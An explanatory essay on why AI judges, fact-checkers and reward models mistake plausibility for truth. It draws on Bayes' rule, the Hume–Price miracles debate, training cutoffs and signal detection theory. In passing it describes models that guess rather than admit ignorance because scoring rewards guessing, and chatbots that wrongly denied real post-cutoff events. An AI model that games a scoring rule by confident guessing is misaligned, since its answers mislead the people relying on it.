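# When plausibility and truth come apart in AI verification and judging

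## Plausibility, typicality and truth

A claim can sound true or false regardless of whether it is. For example, Mercury is the planet nearest to Earth when distance is averaged over time, but someone judging by how claims sound would probably reject that and accept the false claim that it is Venus.

Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet, to about 0.28 astronomical units (one unit is Earth's distance from the Sun). Several educational websites give that figure as the average distance, because they subtract the radius of one orbit from the radius of the other. But Stockman, Monroe and Cordner (2019) point out in *Venus is not Earth's closest neighbor* that Venus is just as often on the far side of the Sun, 1.72 units away. They put the true average at 1.14 units for Venus and 1.04 for Mercury. Roughly, the near and far passes cancel, but a planet's sideways displacement only adds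 distance, so the planet with the smallest orbit is closest on average. By the same reasoning, Mercury is on average the nearest planet to Neptune.

People now give this sort of judging to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models check facts, grade answers, review research and score the outputs of other models during training. In each of these jobs, a model can mistake how familiar or believable a claim sounds for how likely it is to be true, and so reject some surprising truths and accept some believable errors. To describe this failure, we need to distinguish three notions that people often conflate in everyday speech.

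Plausibility is how believable a claim seems given background knowledge, before the judge weighs the specific evidence for it. In *A Model of Plausibility*, the cognitive scientists Connell and Keane (2006) treat it as fit with prior knowledge. A scenario fits well if several separate things the judge already knows support it, if it needs no convoluted explanation, and if the judge does not have to invent much to make it work. "The balloon landed on the pin and melted" seems less plausible than "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" because it needs an extra assumption, perhaps a very hot pin, though nothing rules it out. Plausibility comes in degrees, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) uses a five-point scale from "Impossible" to "Very Likely".

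Plausibility also depends on who is judging. A Finn finds it obvious that a lake can freeze hard enough in winter to walk on, but a sensible person who had never seen or heard of ice might well refuse to believe it.

Typicality is how closely a text resembles what a model has usually seen, and researchers often measure it by the probability the model assigns to the words. It depends on the wording, whereas plausibility depends on the claim. Rewriting "the cat sat on the mat" in the English of a legal contract makes it less typical, but the claim remains just as plausible. A typical sentence can be false, like the stock phrase "humans use only ten percent of their brains". A sentence can also be untypical because what it states is obvious. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, for example. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) discusses this habit as reporting bias, and *Do ever larger octopi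 still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) adds that texts dwell on what is unusual about a situation instead. A model that merely memorised which words occur near each other would therefore learn a skewed picture of the world.

Even researchers blur plausibility and typicality. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) surveys work on why "using a fork" is more plausible than "eating a fork". Most of that work measures plausibility by human ratings, but attempts to predict those ratings have relied on statistics of text, first from counts of word pairs and more recently from language models. When researchers replace the ratings with such a statistic, they are using typicality as a proxy for plausibility.

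A claim is true if it corresponds to a state of affairs. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) adopts this definition, and it is enough here. Philosophers have rival theories of truth, but Mercury's average distance from Earth does not depend on which theory is right, or on how many websites say Venus is closer.

### The four cells

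A claim can be plausible or implausible, and true or false, which gives four combinations. The table shows what happens in each when a judge has the usual schoolbook picture of the solar system and goes by plausibility alone.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "Venus orbits closer to the Sun than Earth does." Accepted, rightly. | "Venus is on average the nearest planet to Earth." Accepted, wrongly. |
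| **Implausible** | "Mercury is on average the nearest planet to Neptune." Rejected, wrongly. | "Saturn is on average the nearest planet to Earth." Rejected, rightly. |

The Neptune sentence is a surprising truth, which is a claim that is true but has low plausibility for the judge. The sentence about Venus as nearest neighbour is a plausible error, which is a claim or answer that is false but sounds right to the judge. Both definitions mention the judge because a claim can change cells when the judge changes. For example, an astronomer who has read the article on Mercury no longer finds its conclusion surprising.

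Judging claims by their plausibility can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach defend a similar practice, relying on "processing fluency", the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people tend to believe statements they take in easily. The defence is that repetition is evidence of truth, because speakers mostly say what they think is true. The Great Pyramid has one present height and many possible wrong ones, so people repeat the correct figure more often than any single wrong one, unless a particular error catches on, as the one about Venus did.

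The defence is limited because familiarity does not help separate true from false among familiar statements. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to take in. On that assumption, the chance that a familiar statement is true equals the share of truths among the statements a person has met, so familiarity is a decent guide where most of what circulates is true. The result changes if one counts every statement that somebody could make. A reviewer of their article supposed that one possible statement in 1,000 is true, that one truth in three feels fluent, and that one falsehood in 1,000 does. A fluent statement then has about one chance in four of being true, which is 250 times the chance for a random statement but still less than even.

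The information people encounter can also be true but unrepresentative. Reber and Unkelbach cite work by Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) in which stomach cancer was about five times as common a cause of death as homicide, but the news media covered homicide far more. Even if every news report were accurate, a reader who estimated the two risks from how often each was mentioned would wrongly conclude that homicide was the more common cause of death.

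Suppose a judge relies only on plausibility to assess 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. If 860 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones sound plausible, the judge is right 930 times. It gets wrong the 40 true claims that sound implausible and the 30 false ones that sound plausible, which are all the claims where plausibility and truth differ. The overall accuracy of 93% does not reveal this, nor does it predict the judge's accuracy on a different mix of claims, such as one made up entirely of claims about last week's news, unexpected laboratory results, or answers that an earlier process selected because they sounded good.

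Real judges also look at evidence, so we should expect them to favor plausible claims somewhat, but not to judge by plausibility alone. Bayes' theorem determines how much the prior odds justify favoring these claims. Detecting a stronger preference than that requires separate measures of a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones and its general readiness to accept claims.

### What a language model's probabilities measure

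A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It does so one piece at a time: given the text so far, it gives every possible next word (strictly, every "token", a word or part of a word) a probability. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To write, the model samples a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns the probabilities in training by guessing the next word, as Vassar's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, explains. A training program shows the model a huge amount of text with the continuation hidden, compares the model's guess with the word that followed, and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that word a little more probable next time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook,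 calls this stage pretraining.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a distribution that weights strings by their probability of occurring in a language. Truth is not part of the definition. An older example, in *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, is a hypothetical translation program that has to choose between "Ask applicants many questions" and "Roast applicants on a spit". A language model picks the first because people write sentences like it more often, regardless of whether anyone asked the applicants questions.

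Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, break the probability of a string into parts. In their framework a writer has a message m and puts it into words either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0), and the probability of the string s sums over the possibilities:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability that somebody expresses the message m, which differs from the probability that m is true. For example, "He went to the store" should get a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", since writers refer to some man or other far more often than to a Cordelia. The first sentence should still get the higher probability even if Cordelia went to the store and no man did.

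An answer's probability also depends on its wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer but have to share the available probability. A correct answer with many synonyms can therefore score lower than a wrong answer with only one name. Length matters too. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so a long, careful true statement will usually be less probable than a short false one.

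Still, the probabilities of words carry a great deal of information about the world, for much the same reason that familiarity helps people. Most writers try to tell the truth about most things, and true accounts agree with one another more than false ones do. A model cannot predict an encyclopedia well without learning much of what is in it. Probability becomes a poor guide to truth where many writers make the same mistake. *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has high likelihood under the distribution of the training text. It argued that a model that learns this distribution better should produce more of these answers, so making models larger would not be enough to eliminate them.

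The link also fails where the text has no pattern to learn, and here the case is mathematical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from plausible strings, some valid and some erroneous, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then turn the model into a classifier: it labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They test this imaginary classifier on a mixture, half valid training text and half random plausible errors, and prove that, up to correction terms that are often small,

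rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification

A model that cannot tell valid strings from erroneous ones will also write erroneous ones. A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, all equally plausible, and no rule predicts the date from the name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model of how people write.

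A model used as a judge can assess a claim without relying on the probability of the claim's wording. One can ask it "Is this claim true?", let it reason or search, and read its verdict. The probability of "yes" is still a word probability, but the word now answers a question about the claim, and training can make that answer depend more or less closely on the facts.

### Cutoffs, judges and rewards

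A model's parametric knowledge is what it stores in its weights during training, as opposed to what someone shows it in the conversation. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 as the training cutoff for a model that the company released on 1 September 2026. It gives the same month for the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two dates can differ because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the last months before a training cutoff are thinly covered. The gap between the cutoff and the present widens for as long as a model stays in use, and Anthropic plans to keep this one in use until at least September 2027.

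Anything later has to reach the model through the conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage about the June 2026 suspension of two other Claude models from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5. The passage says that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice" and tells it not to deny them.

An AI judge is a model that grades, ranks or verifies claims or the outputs of other models, and such judges are used routinely. Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude model answers 1,350 pairs of requests and another grades the answers, and a test of honesty in which an AI model reviews about 4,100 simulated sessions for misleading behaviour. Often the person who sets up the grading supplies a reference answer, which the judge is to treat as correct. If the reference is "Mercury", the right answer, a judge whose parametric knowledge favours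 Venus has to set that knowledge aside. But if the reference is mistakenly "Venus", a judge that follows it will mark "Mercury" wrong.

Judgments also shape models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the method to earlier work on learning from people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives any answer a score, and the gap between two scores usually determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns what people preferred, so it can also learn their mistakes. For example, a rater who believes that Venus is the nearest planet will prefer the answer "Venus". In a variant,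 reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge makes the comparisons, and its mistakes pass into training in the same way.

Simple marking schemes also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a blank or an "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than answering "I don't know".

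## How much doubt a surprising claim deserves

A person who has never seen ice has some reason to disbelieve a traveller who talks of walking across a lake. Hume, in *Of Miracles*, an essay of 1748, mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and holds that the prince "reasoned justly". The essay's real target is testimony for miracles, but the argument bears on any report that clashes with what the hearer has experienced. It runs roughly as follows:

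1. Experience is the only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person proportions belief to the evidence.
2. Trust in witnesses rests on experience too. People believe reports because they have usually found that reports match the facts.
3. A miracle is a violation of a law of nature. Uniform experience supports such a law, so the case against a miracle is as strong as any case from experience can be.
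4. Testimony for a miracle therefore sets one body of experience against another. The stronger wins, but only with the force that remains after subtracting the weaker.
5. So no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

The second half of the essay argues that no actual testimony has met this standard, because witnesses to miracles have been too few or too poorly educated, people enjoy wonder, and a believer may lie for a holy cause. Hume concludes in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, which contains the essay, that no testimony for a miracle "has ever amounted to a probability". Editions before 1768 made the stronger claim that none ever could.

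Richard Price, a minister and an early student of probability, replied to Hume in 1767. Price had prepared for the press the posthumous paper of Thomas Bayes, after whom Bayes' rule is named, and *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) argues that he took up that work to refute Hume on miracles. In his reply, reprinted with a modern critique in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, Price first observes that nearly everything people report was very improbable beforehand. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet an ordinary report of the result is enough to convince anyone.

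Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints only uncommon facts, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. A reader who rejected nine such stories because each event was less common than an error by the newspaper would, on average, reject six true ones. Hume wrote to Price that the argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

### Bayes' rule and the lottery

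Bayes' rule shows where Price was right and where he went too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in odds form in its entry on miracles. With H for the claim, ¬H for its denial and E for the evidence, it reads:

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

The upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before this evidence arrives. The first fraction on the right, the prior odds, expresses the claim's plausibility as a number. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, divides the chance that this report would appear if the claim were true by the chance that it would appear if the claim were false, called the false-report rate. Multiplying the two fractions gives the posterior odds, the odds after hearing the report. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99%.

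Suppose a lottery has 10 million tickets and a reporter gives the winning number correctly 99% of the time. When the reporter is wrong, every wrong number is equally likely. The reporter now says that ticket 4,071,385 has won. If it did win, the chance of this report was 99%. If it did not, the reporter had to make a mistake (a 1% chance) and also give this number out of 9,999,999 wrong ones, a combined chance of about one in a billion.

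posterior odds = (1 / 9,999,999) × 0.99 / (0.01 / 9,999,999) = 99

So the report is 99% likely to be true, however many tickets there are. A larger lottery makes the reported result less probable, but it also makes a false report of that result less probable by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

Hume's maxim, on its most natural reading, gives the wrong answer here. The reporter making an error (1 in 100) is far less remarkable than that ticket winning (1 in 10 million), so a hearer who follows the maxim would disbelieve the report. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, attributes the mistake to Hume overlooking the many ways a report can be false. Under Millican's repaired maxim, a report makes an event more likely than not only if the event's probability is greater than the chance that this particular event would be falsely reported if it had not happened.

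Price overreached in the other direction. He held that if a witness errs one time in ten and has no motive to deceive, the odds are nine to one that any report from that witness is true, however improbable the event. One of his own examples refutes this, in which someone draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. A witness who mistakes a white ball can only call it black, so false reports of black outnumber true ones, and a report of black has only a 1 in 12 chance of being true. Earman makes the point with one white ball among 1,000, where the same witness's report of white has only a 1 in 112 chance of being true. Millican's example is a medical test that is right 99.9% of the time, for a condition that affects one person in a million. Only about one in 1,002 positive results is correct, so Hume's doubt is fully justified here.

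In automated checking, a checker that answers only "true" or "false" is like the witness to the ball, because it has only one possible wrong answer for each claim. Two programs that independently compute the same eight-digit number are more like the lottery reporter, because they are very unlikely to produce the same wrong number if their mistakes are unrelated.

### One post or several outlets

News has no ticket count to set the prior, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a head of government has resigned overnight, and that, given what a reader knew yesterday, the chance of this was 1 in 10,000. The reader sees one anonymous post reporting it. Assume such a post was certain to appear if the resignation happened and had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing if it didn't.

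posterior odds = (1 / 9,999) × (1 / 0.01) ≈ 1 / 100

The post has made the resignation about a hundred times as likely as before, but the probability is still just under 1%, so the reader should still disbelieve it. Then several news outlets report the resignation, and the chance that all of them would do so falsely is 1 in a million.

posterior odds = (1 / 9,999) × (1 / 0.000001) ≈ 100

Now the probability is about 99%, even though the event was equally improbable beforehand in both calculations. A judge who considers only how surprising the claim is uses just one of the two numbers that determine this probability, and so must treat the post and the joint reports alike.

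A lack of reports can also be evidence. If the outlets had a 99% chance of reporting a real resignation by the next morning, and would almost never report a false one, then a morning without reports divides the odds by 100. This exactly offsets the increase from the post and returns the chance of a resignation to 1 in 10,000.

The conclusion here does not need precise figures, though it is fair to object that nobody has measured these. Vanderburgh, who defends Hume against Earman in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (2005), argues in later work that numerical probability applies only to a narrow range of cases, such as games of chance. Even if the prior were ten times smaller, the post would leave the probability of the resignation at about 0.1% and the outlets would bring it to 91%. A judge needs a rough sense of whether a false report of this event, through this channel, is rarer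 than the event.

### Copies, motives and forgeries

Three outlets that would each report the event falsely 1 time in 100 have a joint false-report rate of 1 in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), but only if their errors are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three are repeating a single source that is also wrong 1 time in 100. The joint false-report rate is then about 1 in 1,000, and the probability of the resignation drops from 99% to about 9%. Even a small chance of copying lowers the probability this much because one source is much more likely to be wrong than three are to be wrong independently.

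If witnesses are truly independent, even unreliable ones can together provide strong evidence. If each reports the event with probability p when it happened and q when it did not, n such reports multiply the prior odds by (p/q)ⁿ. Earman, developing an argument by the mathematician Charles Babbage, shows that p need only exceed q for the posterior probability to approach certainty as witnesses accumulate. For example, if each witness would affirm an event 80% of the time when it happened and 60% of the time when it did not, 33 witnesses all affirming a 1 in 10,000 event would make it more likely than not.

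But independent testimony may be rare. Ahmed (2015), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that successive testimonies are plausibly never independent, even when the witnesses have not colluded. He concedes that enough of them can still outweigh the initial doubt if the force of each new one does not diminish too quickly. Earman himself would not believe in alien abductions on the word of hundreds of millions of witnesses, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. Many self-described abductees draw similar captors, and he takes the similarity as evidence that media stories and television documentaries influenced them.

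A motive to deceive can destroy a report's credibility even when the source has an excellent record. Suppose the lottery reporter, still right 99% of the time, has a bet on ticket 4,071,385 and names it in half of all false reports. The chance of a false report of that number rises from one in a billion to one in 200, and the probability that the ticket won, given the report, falls from 99% to about 1 in 50,000. Price likewise would doubt a report that a certain number had been drawn if the reporter knew of a wager on it, but would believe the same report from a stranger who knew of no wager.

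Price also noticed that people would readily believe that number 1,500 came up first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, though the two are equally probable. He explained that a person making up a result to cause a stir is more likely to choose number 1. So when someone may have designed a claim to surprise, its surprisingness lowers the prior and also, rightly, raises the estimated false-report rate. A series of such claims is even less credible. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew discusses a man called Henry who tells story after story about meeting celebrities. McGrew argues that Henry loses credibility largely because his stories are about several unconnected events, as if one person kept winning the lottery. An honest man might have any one of these meetings, but a long run of them is much easier to invent than to experience.

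Selection can also favour surprising truths. Newspapers print unusual events because they are unusual, and a quiz-setter who asks which planet is nearest to Earth on average is probably asking because the answer is not Venus. An ordinary claim, meanwhile, can have a high rate of false reports. Hume's example is village gossip about marriages. Two young people of equal rank need only meet twice before the whole neighbourhood says they are engaged. People start the rumour because it is plausible, whether or not it is true.

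Fabricated documents also raise the false-report rate, but less visibly. A letterhead or a well-phrased quotation used to be some evidence that a document was real, because forging it took effort. Language models can now write a convincing press release in seconds, so these features are nearly as likely in a forgery as in a real document and barely change the odds. Ten documents from one person are little better evidence than one, since anyone who can forge the first can forge the rest. A judge learns more by checking things the forger doesn't control, such as whether the supposed publisher has the page on its own site or whether a court's register lists the case. The same test applies when a document contradicts a model's memory.

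### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the idea is much older. Peter Annet, a contemporary of Hume, wrote that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Earman regards the idea as a platitude that both sides in the eighteenth-century debate accepted.

The idea that surprising claims need stronger evidence is correct as a platitude, and people need reminding of it. If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, the evidence must be at least 9,999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, just to reach even odds. People who hear that a test is 99.9% accurate tend to forget how rare the disease is. This mistake is now called the base-rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with having implicitly identified it.

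The word "extraordinary" is misleading because it suggests that the evidence must be unusual and impressive. The rule requires only a high likelihood ratio, which ordinary evidence can have. The lottery reporter's announcement is ordinary evidence, and its likelihood ratio is almost a billion. If several independent newsrooms consistently report that a government has fallen, a judge who demands more impressive evidence before accepting it is demanding more than the rule requires.

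The maxim can also lead people to count a claim's improbability twice. According to Earman, Hume's own wording does this. Hume tells the reader to subtract the weaker side from the stronger even after the testimony has proved stronger than the case against the miracle, but that comparison has already taken the weaker side into account. A fact-checker makes the same mistake by working out that a claim is 99% likely and then marking it "unverified" because it sounds strange.

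At its worst, the maxim becomes an excuse not to examine the evidence. Hume praised a cardinal for concluding that a miracle supported by human testimony was "more properly a subject of derision than of argument". Richard Whately mocked this attitude in 1819 by applying Hume's standards to argue that Napoleon had never existed, since no sensible person would believe newspaper accounts of such a career. The satire works because denying Napoleon's existence is also an extraordinary claim. It requires a hoax involving most of Europe, which has a very low prior probability.

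### Zero priors and the training cutoff

Enough evidence can overcome any doubt, as long as the claim's prior probability is above zero. Suppose a claim has a prior of one in a trillion, and each independent report multiplies its odds by 100. Six reports bring it to about even odds, and a seventh brings it to 99%. But if the prior is zero, no evidence can raise it, even if the claim is true, because the prior odds are also zero and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

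Earman's most serious charge is that Hume's account of experience assigns a probability of one to any regularity that has held without exception, which leaves zero for an exception. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons and never verified that one decayed, yet they still pay for experiments to detect a decay, which would be senseless if they gave it no chance. Price's method is more careful. If a solid has landed on the same face a million times in a row, the method gives a probability of 1,000,001 in 1,000,002 that it will do so again, and the small remaining probability lets a contrary observation count.

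A judge with a prior above zero can be just as immovable as one with a prior of zero if they assume that a deceiver would have produced the same evidence, whatever it is. Hume said that if the whole court and parliament swore that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and returned to the throne, he would conclude that the death was faked. That may well be reasonable for a resurrection, but applying the same reasoning to every claim sets every likelihood ratio to one, so no report can change the judge's mind about anything.

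A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and its priors ought to reflect how much time has passed since then. Suppose 5,000 possible events would each astonish someone who had stopped following the news, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any given month.

expected surprises = 5,000 × (1 / 10,000) × months since the cutoff

That is one every two months, or six a year. If the events are independent, the chance that none has happened is 61% after one month and about 0.25% after twelve. By September 2027, fifteen months after Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff, seven or eight would have happened.

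The prior for each individual event also grows. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any month has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of happening at some point in a year. If the false-report rate is still 1 in 100, the anonymous post that left the event's probability below 1% under the one-month prior raises it to about 11% under the one-year prior.

The absence of an event from a model's training data is evidence against it only if the event would have happened before the training cutoff. If a president had fallen from power well before the cutoff, the data would almost certainly include reports of it, so finding none is a good reason for disbelief. For an event after the cutoff, the data would contain no reports whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is one. Some chatbots wrongly treated a lack of reports as evidence when they denied the American capture of Venezuela's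 president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

A model fifteen months past its training cutoff should be almost certain that it has missed several astonishing events. That doesn't make any particular startling claim probable, because people can invent far more events than ever happen, so the model should still doubt a lone anonymous post that reports one.

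## How to measure whether a judge follows truth or plausibility

A judge may reject a surprising truth because it cannot tell the claim from a falsehood, or because it can tell but demands more support than the claim has. These faults need different remedies, and a single accuracy figure cannot show which one is present. Signal detection theory can separate them using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts.

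The theory assumes that each claim has some amount of apparent support, and that the judge accepts the claim if this amount exceeds a threshold. True claims usually have more support than false ones, but the amounts vary, so on a graph the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

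The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(20%) is −0.84. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and is zero for a judge that cannot tell true from false. The decision threshold, c, is the judge's cut-off measured from the midpoint between the curves, and is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one.

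Suppose a judge accepts 95% of plausible true claims and 20% of plausible false ones, but only 60% of surprising true claims and 2% of surprising false ones.

| Claims | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Surprising | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | +0.9 |

The judge tells true from false almost as well among surprising claims as among plausible ones, but it is much stricter about accepting the surprising ones. If half the claims in each group are true, its accuracy is 87.5% on the plausible claims and 79% on the surprising ones. Moving the threshold to zero would raise accuracy on the surprising claims to about 88%. This would be cheaper than switching to a larger model, which someone might do if they saw only the first two accuracy figures and concluded that the judge lacked knowledge.

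Researchers have to calculate d' separately for each level of plausibility. The judge that got 930 out of 1,000 claims right by plausibility alone has a respectable d' of 2.2 when all the claims are pooled. But within each level it accepts either every claim or none, so it doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

The threshold c also needs careful interpretation, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which can move. A judge might hold surprising claims to a higher standard, or it might keep one standard and subtract the same amount of support from every surprising claim, true or false. Both habits produce the same verdicts, so we can't distinguish them using H and F. Similarly, Dong and colleagues say that values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable, because each benchmark has its own mix of examples.

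### Threshold shifts in real models

Two models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. On a benchmark about when to use an external tool, Dong and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 65% and 64% (balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on examples that need the tool and the accuracy on examples that don't). Gemma rarely used the tool, even where it should have, and Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Judges can also make opposite errors when labelling sentences as factual or counterfactual. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that DeepSeek labelled 44.7% of counterfactual sentences as factual, while Kimi labelled 44.4% of factual sentences as counterfactual.

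Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that judges' threshold for acceptance shifted while their discriminability changed little. They asked five models to audit restaurant recommendations, some correct and some breaking one of the customer's requirements, and always included the review that exposed any fault. They varied only the accompanying account of how an assistant had checked its work, making it increasingly elaborate. When the reviews did not indicate which restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% as the account grew. The judges still caught nearly every flawed recommendation, but their acceptance of correct ones dropped from 61% to 40%. Counting acceptance as the positive answer, the threshold c rose from about 0.9 to 1.6, while discriminability, d', stayed between 2.2 and 2.7. The d' values are slightly uncertain because z is infinite at 0%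 and 100%, so the researchers applied a standard correction to rates that extreme.

Warnings can do the same. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models false notices, such as bogus payment requests, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. A warning cut the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate notices that the model handled correctly from 89% to 48%. If acting on a notice counts as accepting it, c rose from −0.3 to +0.8 and d' fell from 1.8 to 1.4. A test containing only false notices would have shown the improvement but missed the worse handling of legitimate ones.

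### When strictness is right

A high threshold is no fault in itself. If most surprising claims are false, a judge ought to be strict with them. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the threshold that yields the most correct verdicts:

best c = ln(share false / share true) / d'

A true claim is e^(x·d') times as likely as a false one to have support at a distance x above the midpoint. By Bayes' rule, a claim with that support is more likely true than false when this ratio exceeds the prior odds against it, which are the share of false claims divided by the share of true ones. Setting the ratio equal to those odds and taking logarithms gives the formula.

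For the invented judge's surprising claims, d' is 2.3. If nine in ten of them are false, the best threshold is ln(9) / 2.3, or about 0.95, so the judge's +0.9 is nearly ideal. If half are true, the best threshold is zero and +0.9 is far too strict. Out of 1,000 surprising claims, the numbers of errors would be:

| Share of claims that are false | Errors at c = +0.9 | Errors at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
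| 90% | 58 | 124 |
| 50% | 210 | 124 |

A judge's threshold alone doesn't show whether the judge is too sceptical. That also depends on the share of true claims among those it judges, which may be very different in a test than in use. A judge used to seeing mostly hoaxes may have a sensible threshold for them, but seem too sceptical in a test where half the claims are true. A good test would therefore tell the judge what share of the claims is true, or vary the share and check whether the judge adjusts its threshold.

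The formula also implies that weaker judges should rely more on the prior odds. With a d' of 1 and nine false claims in ten, the best threshold is 2.2, at which the judge accepts fewer than one true claim in twenty. Rejecting nearly everything is the most accurate policy here, but it makes the judge almost useless for finding surprising truths, and the remedy is better evidence or a better judge.

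Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a threshold is optimal only for a stated purpose, and that it depends on rewards and penalties as much as on how often true and false claims occur. If accepting a falsehood is nine times as bad as rejecting a truth, a judge who sees equal numbers of true and false claims should set the same threshold as one who sees nine falsehoods for every truth and treats both errors as equally bad. Chen and colleagues calculated such a trade-off for their restaurant audits. The elaborate accounts eliminated the last 1.4% of missed errors but raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60%, which is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

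All of this assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption on three small language models answering trivia questions, using the probability of each answer's wording as the measure of support. The assumption failed in every condition, because support varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. When the widths differ, a d' calculated from one pair of rates changes even if only the threshold moves. Suppose the curve for true claims is 1.6 times as wide as the curve for false ones, roughly the ratio that Cacioli's figures for one model suggest, and the centres are 2.5 units apart. A threshold that lets through 20% of false claims gives a d' of 1.9, and one that lets through 2% gives 2.3, although the judge separates true claims from false ones equally well in both cases.

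A safer method is to collect confidence ratings and calculate the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. It needs no threshold and no assumption about bell curves. It doesn't measure strictness either, so researchers still have to report H and F.

### Calibration within each group

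If a judge states probabilities, we can also check whether it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the claims are true. For example, 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely should be true. Calibration is different from discriminability. If 70% of the claims in a set are true, a judge that answers "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help separate the true claims from the false ones.

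Calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge gives 100 claims a 70% chance of being true, and 50 of them are plausible and 50 surprising. If 25 of the plausible claims and 45 of the surprising ones are true, then 70 of the 100 are true and the judge looks perfectly calibrated. But it is 20 points too confident about the plausible claims and 20 points too doubtful about the surprising ones. Adjusting the stated probabilities alone can't fix this, because the judge gave both groups the same number, so the correction also has to take the claim itself into account.

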